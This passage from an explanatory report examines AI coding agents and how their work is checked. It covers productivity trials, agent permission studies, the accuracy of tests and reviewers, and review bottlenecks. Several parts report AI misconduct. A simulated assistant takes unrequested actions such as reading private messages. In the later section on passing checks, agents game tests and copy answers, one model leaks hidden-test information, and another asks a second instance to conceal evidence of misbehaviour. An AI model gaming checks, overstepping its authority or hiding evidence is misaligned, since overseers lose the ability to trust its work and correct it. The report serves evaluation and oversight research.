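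The slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial that eventually covered 57 developers, 143 code bases and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and Bowley warns against presenting the first estimate as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

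METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers.

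Leaving out the people and tasks likely to gain most from AI understates its usefulness. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but the data provide only weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent re-analysis, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. It used assumptions that deliberately favoured high speedups and estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% for the trial overall.

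The first trial had some of the same selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also submitted neatly defined tasks rather than large, open-ended ones, even though AI might have helped more with the latter. Delegation size matters most for these larger tasks, because a new application can be divided in dozens of places, compared with only a few for a two-hour bug fix.

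METR also had trouble measuring time when developers used agents. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. A trial of large delegations would have the same problem, because freeing people to do other work is one of the main reasons to delegate a whole task.

### Assigning the checks at random

A brief search in October 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned developers to small or large delegations, or to earlier or later reviews. The closest experiment was about permission for individual actions, and its participants had no professional software background. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Seven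 actions went beyond the user's request, including buying a lounge pass and reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow or forbid each of these, or have the assistant ask first.

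| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | User sets rules first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on permissions | 142 | 120 | 129 |

Having people review every action blocked slightly more unrequested actions than having the model screen them first, but the difference could be due to chance. People in the screened group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for those who saw every action. Having fewer requests may have made them more attentive, or the requests that reached them may have been harder to judge. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, while the group that saw every action approved 40%, so fewer prompts didn't visibly make people stricter.

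The model's decisions were the same for every participant, and it had sent all seven unrequested actions to the user. Like the preset errors in Zhou and colleagues' study, this makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out part of the risk, because a model could miss such an action and let it through without anyone reviewing it.

Setting rules in advance did worse largely because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Everyone in this group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and Yan counted that as a failure because the assigned task didn't include a call. Yan also put later recruits only in this group, so assignment to it wasn't fully random.

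A coding trial that varies delegation size would need to give the agent the same information in both arrangements. Developers could write out the subtasks for every job before random assignment. The agent would then receive the full list and either stop for review after each subtask or continue to the end. Researchers could score the results with hidden tests and record the developer's active time separately from waiting time.

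Such a trial would also need many more tasks than Kumar and colleagues had. It would take roughly 300 independent tasks in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one from staged work in FeatureLoop. METR's second trial shows that collecting this many tasks is possible, although the developers in it objected to doing half of their tasks without AI. They might object less if they could use an agent for every task and only the timing of their reviews varied.

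## How accurate the checks are: tests, AI reviewers and human reviewers

Scoring such a trial with hidden tests would work only if the tests accepted correct code and rejected wrong code, but even carefully screened tests sometimes reject correct code and accept wrong code. Researchers measure how often a verifier is wrong by giving it work whose faults they already know.

One way to measure a check's accuracy is to plant faults, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in working code and seeing whether any test fails. The researchers then know where every planted fault is, but these faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Another way is to search a project's history for a bug that somebody fixed, trace it back to the pull request that introduced it, and have a reviewer examine that pull request. These faults are real, but they include only those that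 somebody eventually noticed. If the reviewer reports a different problem, the history may not show whether it is genuine.

Recall is the share of wrong changes that a verifier rejects, so it equals 100% minus the false-acceptance rate. Precision is the share of its rejections that are right, and it depends on how common wrong changes are. The earlier verifier, which accepts a quarter of wrong changes and rejects a tenth of correct ones, has 75% recall however common wrong changes are, but its precision varies a great deal.

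| Wrong changes among 100 | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | Precision | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 30 | 6 | 83% | 15.6% |
| 20 | 15 | 8 | 65% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 9.6 | 24% | 1.1% |

If an agent improves and the verifier stays the same, most of the verifier's rejections become false alarms. A developer who gets used to dismissing them may also dismiss correct rejections.

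### Tests that reject correct work

Researchers have looked especially closely at the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI models try to fix real issues from open-source Python projects. Some tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, while regression tests should pass both before and after. The model sees none of these tests. In 2024, engineers screened a larger set of problems for unfair tests, and the 500 that remained make up SWE-bench Verified.

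That screening missed many flaws, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. In one of these problems, the tests cover three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one.

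OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 59.4% also isn't a false-rejection rate, which would require counting how many correct fixes the tests rejected.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

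Some of the flawed tests let incomplete work through. Engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Models also passed many tasks that the engineers considered broken. The best pass rate OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of those solutions may still have been correct, since a model can guess an unstated requirement.

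OpenAI attributes many of these flaws to the fact that developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Tests in an ordinary code base can have the same problem when a harness uses them to check an agent's work. If a test requires a particular function name, the harness may send correct code back for repair several times, and each repair could break something.

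### Patches that pass the tests but aren't ready to merge

METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. Relative to that baseline, about half of those AI patches were good enough to merge.

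Reviewers' judgments also vary. In the human baseline, maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections may reflect changed standards or finer points of style, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The maintainers rejected AI patches for several reasons, including unsolved issues, damage to other code and poor code quality. A patch with poor code quality can still work correctly, so the tests pass broken patches less often than the merge decisions suggest. The developer still has to deal with the quality problems, though. The agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, and METR doesn't rule out that they could have met the maintainers' standards with better instructions.

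METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. For its audit, OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models struggled with, while METR's sample was small and not random, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Even in a random sample of 27 issues, one such case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

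The human patches in the study changed about 17 lines on average, so the tasks were small. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used larger tasks, whose human patches averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts at 18 tasks, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests. Four had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its main function. The staff estimated that repairing a patch that had passed would take someone 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original task had taken. Four patches from an old model are weak evidence about current failure rates, but they show that code can pass the tests and still need a lot of work from the person who receives it.

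Time horizons also depend on who or what checks the work. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. METR considers the large gap reliable but the exact figures less so, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Checks that AI models write

A second check can catch faults that simple tests miss. In *More with Less* (2026), agents translated parallel scientific code, and a basic check compiled each result, ran it and examined the output. A language model then reviewed 999 results more strictly and rejected 117 that had passed the basic check. In 31 of these, the agent had left a placeholder instead of the real calculation. Another 28 had numerical errors, and 25 had skipped verification.

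The second verifier can also be wrong. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), AI models looked for patches that passed the tests but were wrong, and confirmed them with counterexamples (inputs that expose the fault). Two people checked 15 of these patches. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12. The researchers then turned the counterexamples into new tests, keeping only those that passed with the reference solution and with every patch not labelled as wrong. A developer who finds a fault can also write a test for it, so that later checks catch it automatically.

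AI-written checks often fail completely instead of making occasional mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports one setting in which GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote checks for 222 tasks. The check accepted every correct example on 131 tasks, none on 69, and only some on 22. Running each check on a single correct example would have exposed 69 of the 91 checks that rejected correct work. In the charity's import job, the example could be a small file that the developer has already converted by hand.

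The software that runs the checks can fail too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a system that keeps the verifier separate from the agent that builds the software. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifier's tests were false, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification left open. A larger source of error was the researchers' test harness, which reported every parametrized test (one that runs repeatedly with different inputs) as failed. The researchers discovered the problem only when a building agent rejected the reported failures. An agent that treated every failed test as proof of a fault would have kept changing code that worked.

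### AI reviewers on known bugs

An AI reviewer reads a code change and comments on what seems wrong. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 SWE-bench bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and gave those pull requests to nine review systems. The best system found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A developer who judged it by how useful its comments were could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches.

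Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, report much better results on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and developers found the other half later. The team counted a bug as found if it appeared among the reviewer's five most serious findings.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
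|---|---:|---:|
| Known bugs in the first five findings | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Caught by people before merging | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Discovered after merging | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| Known bugs in the first finding alone | 36.2% | 42.3% |
| Average findings per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |

The newer model's recall is 24 percentage points higher than the older model's when the first five findings count, but only six points higher when just the first counts. Part of the improvement therefore comes from longer reviews, which take developers more time to read. Yang and colleagues measured only recall, not how many of the additional findings were false alarms.

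The two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. The strongest model Pereira and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, which is older than Opus 5. Their simplest setup gave the model only the changed lines, while Yang and colleagues' reviewers could explore the whole repository and run code. The bugs also came from different projects, and each team used its own AI judges to decide whether a comment identified the bug. When three experts classified 60 comments for Pereira and colleagues, pairs agreed on only 48% to 75% of them. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review agents identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, which falls between the two benchmarks' results.

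Performance on open-source projects also overstates what some companies can expect. On 800 bugs from two large private repositories, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set. The charity's date mistake isn't visible there either, because the parser looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how the offices write dates.

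### When a warning is worth reading

OpenAI deliberately gives up some recall in its own reviewer to get higher precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers ignore or switch off a noisy reviewer, which then protects nobody. They judge a possible comment by its expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

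Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. With these times, the verifier in the earlier table would be worth consulting if four changes in 100 were wrong, but not if only three were. A style comment that would save only four minutes isn't worth five minutes of checking, even if it is certainly right.

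At OpenAI, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures are a rough guide to precision, since an author can follow bad advice or ignore good advice. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewer missed.

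AI reviewers also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls this overcorrection and tests a way to reduce it. When the reviewer reports a fault, it also proposes a fix, and a program runs the original and fixed code on existing and newly generated tests. If both pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the program overturns the rejection. But this filter needs good tests. If none contains an ambiguous date, the program could overturn a correct warning about the charity's parser.

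### One model as author, tester and reviewer

There is limited evidence of how often this happens in code review. OpenAI's code generator, Codex, and its code reviewer use the same underlying model. When Trębacz and colleagues varied the reviewer's computing time, it consistently found more of the previously identified issues in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it had less time. A shared blind spot could explain this, but so could differences between the two sets of bugs. The researchers say they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. Code authors act on the reviewer's comments at similar rates for both kinds of code (46% and 53%), which suggests that the reviewer is still useful on Codex's code, but these rates don't count faults that both the generator and the reviewer miss, because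 those faults produce no comment.

The independent benchmarks don't settle the question either. SWE-bench dates from 2023, so people almost certainly wrote the faulty code that Pereira and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues' changes run from 2015 to 2026, and many predate coding agents. In an experiment, several models could write code and then review their own and one another's work. If each model missed more faults in its own code than the others did, that would be direct evidence of a shared blind spot.

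Using another company's model as the reviewer may help, but it won't supply information that neither model has. Inaccurate pull request descriptions and code comments can also mislead review agents, as Yang and colleagues found in some cases. Coding agents often write both, so the reviewer may take their mistaken assumptions as facts. A developer can give the reviewer the original request and a few known correct results instead of relying on the agent's account of its work.

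Human review can cover some of the gaps. Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their open-source set, compared with 50% for people alone. Both figures depend on the benchmark's design, which counts half of the bugs as human catches by definition. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The estimate assumes that people would find the same bugs after reading an AI review as they did without one. However, Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews redirected expert reviewers' attention. The experts found more minor issues with the AI reviews but no more serious ones, and they didn't save time.

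### Human reviewers and the size of a change

Advice to keep changes small often includes a limit of 400 lines. *Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (Shah, 2026), a guide from the toolmaker Augment Code, says that human review effectiveness collapses beyond that. The limit comes from a 2006 study of reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, which sold review software. SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at once and about 500 lines an hour, because reviewers reported fewer faults per line in larger changes and at higher speeds. But nobody knew how many faults each change contained, so the larger changes may have had fewer faults per line to begin with.

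*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a later study that points the same way but uses a different measure. Bosu and colleagues found in 2015 that the share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files. The paper also cites another older study, which found that most defects identified in review made code harder to understand or change but didn't affect how it worked. The number of review comments is therefore a poor measure of how many functional bugs reviewers catch.

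*Does Order Matter?* (2026), a more recent study of pull request size and later bugs, complicates the advice. Reviewers paid less attention as pull requests grew, as expected, but the risk of a later bug was lowest at around 10 files and higher for very small and very large changes. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. These results don't isolate reviewers' skill, because later bugs also depend on how many faults the author introduced and which files the change touched. For example, a one-file change to a payment system may be riskier than ten files of new help pages.

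Yang and colleagues measured how the size of a change affects whether AI reviewers find known bugs, adjusting for other differences between changes. The odds of finding the bug were 41% lower when the number of changed lines, measured on a logarithmic scale, was one standard deviation higher. A reviewer with a 70% chance of finding a bug in one change would have about a 58% chance in a change larger by that amount. Some of this drop may come from counting only the first five findings, because a large change is more likely to contain other faults that take up those places.

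Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to find. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching a bug that required other information would have a 72% chance of catching a visible one. Dividing a task can improve detection by giving the reviewer less to read, but this result suggests that very small pieces can worsen it by separating lines that look wrong only when read together. For example, a reviewer who receives the charity's validation code and duplicate check together can see that they compare names differently, while one who receives only the duplicate check has to look up the validation code. *Does Order Matter?* suggests that this lack of context may be one reason very small pull requests have a higher risk.

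Human reviewers may also become less careful as they review more of agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Over the same period in the same repositories, approval of human-written pull requests fell, and the median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with reviewers starting to approve agents' work out of habit. But the agents may also have become more reliable without the size of their pull requests changing. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting the faults in the approved changes.

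Yang and colleagues also compared what people and AI reviewers catch. People did relatively better on problems that make code hard to maintain, and relatively worse on severe bugs and bugs that make software unreliable. The comparison may be unfair to people on severe bugs, because it counts a human miss only if somebody later discovers and reports the bug, and developers are more likely to report a bug that crashes the program than one that misaligns a button.

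### Passing a check without doing the task

An agent can also pass a check by exploiting a weakness in it. If the charity's test file contains 03/04/1990, which should be read as 3 April, the agent could add a rule for that one date and leave the parser unchanged. The test would pass, but the parser would still get birthdays wrong in the next file.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer passes the tests, even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose the agent cannot solve a task, and each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent and the harness allows ten, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A false-acceptance rate measured on single attempts would badly understate this risk.

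Agents can also find answers instead of working them out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. In METR's 2025 study, several agents found the original human pull request on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. A model can remember an answer from training, too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the model referred in its reasoning to a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. It knew about the parameter from the project's release notes.

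Cheating can change an evaluation's result completely. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

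| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out these runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains much of the uncertainty in the middle row. Counting them as failures makes sense for someone who needs the task done, but it may understate what the model could do if it worked within the rules. Any cheating that METR didn't detect would make the 11.3-hour estimate too high. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

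Researchers can make cheating harder by controlling what an agent can see. Yang and colleagues removed all later project history from their review tasks, restricted internet access and audited the agents' activity afterwards. A developer can keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, and check the command log when the agent passes a difficult task unexpectedly quickly.

An AI reviewer needs similar protection from the agent it checks. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Keeping the coding agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with its auto-mode classifier, removes one way for the agent to influence the verdict.

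## What companies and code repositories show

Even accurate reviewers help only if they have time to read the changes. Company records and public repositories show what happens to review when agents produce many more changes than before. These sources cover far more work than any experiment, but nobody assigned the tools at random, and the records rarely show how much an agent did between checks.

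### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business-software company through such a change. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use Cursor and Claude Code without spending limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

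The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. A second comparison, meant to isolate the effect of AI, measured how each developer's output changed after they first used the tools, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. The estimated effect depends heavily on the method.

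| Comparison | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---:|
| Before and after, with no adjustment | 109% |
| Effect of adoption plus use up to April 2026, adjusted for calendar month | 46% |
| Average effect of adoption, adjusted for calendar month | 22% |
| Average effect, compared only with developers who hadn't yet adopted | 14% or 18%, depending on the method |

The last two estimates are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think both estimates are too low, because these methods attribute much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to the date rather than to AI. They prefer the 46% estimate, but most of it comes from a correlation between developers' accumulated AI use and their output. Causation could run the other way, since a developer who ships more code also accumulates more AI-written code. He and colleagues also cite a study of 16,223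 Microsoft engineers, who opened about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. That study has the same problem, because those may have been the weeks when the engineers had the most work to do.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by cutting the same work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The data didn't include the company's release records or issue tracker, so it can't show how much the added code accomplished. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

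### Twice as many pull requests per reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many as before, and automated reviewers took over much of the checking.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
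| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewer examined it | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, partly because the total number of pull requests also grew. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

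In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, a slowdown that average figures don't show. That threshold fell in early 2026, but only because more changes skipped detailed human review, which let the company keep up even though its reviewers were no faster. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the threshold rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

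Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging or closing than the same author's other pull requests of similar size that month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. AI didn't necessarily cause this difference, because the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

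### What flat revert rates say about quality

Despite the lighter human review, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. If lighter review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, reverts should have become more common. The figures are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence that quality stayed the same.

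If developers open more pull requests, the number that break something grows even when their share stays constant. The researchers estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and total pull requests by 1.8. Customers are affected by how many features break, rather than by the share of pull requests that broke something.

Developers also repair many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6 times, more than any other kind, but it isn't clear whether they repaired old faults or new ones. To look for signs of new faults, He and colleagues counted bug fixes that the same developer opened in the same repository within a week of an AI-written change. These were 5.3 percentage points more common than after other changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so the developers were mostly just busier. The count leaves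 out repairs made by a colleague or more than a week later.

Reverts also depend on somebody noticing the fault. If 5% of merged changes are faulty and developers notice and revert 40% of those, the revert rate is 2%. The rate is also 2% if 8% are faulty and developers notice and revert only a quarter of them. The charity's date parser would probably never appear in these statistics, because the wrong dates look valid and whoever found the mistake would correct the parser rather than revert the import feature.

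In the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. This figure doesn't show how often developers had to undo AI-written changes.

Counts of production incidents would be a better measure, but the available ones are hard to trust. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, relays figures in which incidents per pull request rose 242.7% and monthly incidents rose 57.9%. Both could be true of the same teams only if monthly pull requests fell by more than half, so the two figures probably average over teams in different ways.

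### More code, but no clear rise in finished work

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton had issue-tracker records, which the single-company study lacked. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, they used data from Jellyfish, an engineering-analytics company, on more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. They compared each company before and after it adopted coding agents.

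| Measure | Change after agents arrived |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Tasks and features completed in trackers such as Jira | No significant change |
| Average time from pull request to merge | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

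Press accounts disagree on some details. The summary of TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* attributes the 49% to comments, but the article's text gives 35% for comments and says average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, a 49% increase. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, and AI wrote 23.3% of review comments. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) says agents took part in reviewing 10.8% of pull requests, while UA.News says they were responsible for 10.8% of pull requests. In either case, people still did most of the reviewing.

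Chen and Stratton found no change in the tasks' size or complexity, so the lack of a significant rise in completed tasks doesn't seem to be because teams were finishing larger ones. A finding of "no significant change" also doesn't rule out a modest rise.

It is also uncertain whether agents caused the longer reviews. Companies chose when to adopt agents, and other things may have changed at the same time. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, notes that some companies may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would slow reviews even if the code was no worse. It also reports that pull requests didn't get larger, so the doubling in requests for changes may mean that agents submit poorer drafts. If so, adding reviewers would address the slow reviews but not their cause.

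An earlier version of the research covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and also found no significant rise in features shipped. Jellyfish wrote at the time that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster. The change from that speedup to the later 49% slowdown may reflect the move from tools that complete a developer's code to agents that write most of it.

### From lines of code to releases

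*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to follow code as far as public releases. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work alone until a task is done.

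| Activity per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Accounts of this paper give different figures because some cover only one kind of tool. IT Brew reports that lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, which are the effects of interactive agents alone. The 30% increase in releases is for all three kinds of tool together. Infobae says the study covered more than 500,000 developers, a number that may come from a version later than the May 2026 one or may be a mistake.

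Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with weak links, meaning stages where people still have to do the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, a single stage with this elasticity produces

output = [½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of work arriving from the agent and *H* is the human effort applied to it, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity, but the ceiling exists with any weights.

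The researchers derived the 0.25 from the same shrinking effects it is meant to explain, so it isn't independent evidence that people are the cause. Reviewers also can't be responsible for much of the shrinkage, because it happens before developers open a pull request. Lines of code rose 17-fold, but commits rose not quite threefold. Agents may write longer code for the same job, or developers may discard much of the code.

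Releases are also an imperfect measure of delivery. A team that publishes a new version every month can double the work in each one without increasing the count. Some of the gap could also be code that developers have written but not yet released. The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

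The estimates don't come from a randomised experiment either. A developer may start using an agent at the beginning of a new project, when they would have written more code anyway. Matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity doesn't remove this problem. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

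### A simple queue

A team can write more code and deliver no more software if its reviewers have little time to spare. Suppose reviewers can complete *c* reviews a day and send back a share *r* of what they review, which then needs another review. Developers open *n* new pull requests a day. The team can merge at most *c*(1 − *r*) a day. If *n* is below that limit, and both arrivals and review times vary at random in the way that standard queueing models assume, a pull request spends an average of

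1 / [*c*(1 − *r*) − *n*] days

waiting for review or in review, not counting the time its author takes to correct it.

| Reviews possible per day | New pull requests per day | Sent back | Merged per day | Average time in review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 8 | 10% | 8 | 1 day |
| 10 | 8.8 | 10% | 8.8 | 5 days |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 | Keeps rising; backlog grows by 1 a day |
| 10 | 10 | 20% | 8 | Keeps rising; backlog grows by 2 a day |
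| 13 | 10 | 20% | 10 | 2.5 days |

In the second row, 10% more pull requests make the wait five times as long, because the team had little spare capacity. In the fourth row, developers open 25% more pull requests than in the first, but the team still merges eight a day, because extra reviews of returned work use up the capacity that would have gone to new work.

Chen and Stratton's figures resemble the fourth row, with 23% more pull requests and nearly twice the share sent back. If total employment stayed the same, 14% more reviewers would each have about 8% more pull requests to review, not counting the extra comments. With 23% more pull requests, each open 49% longer, a company would have about 83% more open at any time.

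A review backlog eventually stops growing because authors give up, reviewers read less carefully, or the team lets some changes skip review, as the company with the doubling target did. A project can also limit submissions. *The final bottleneck* describes an open-source project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust.

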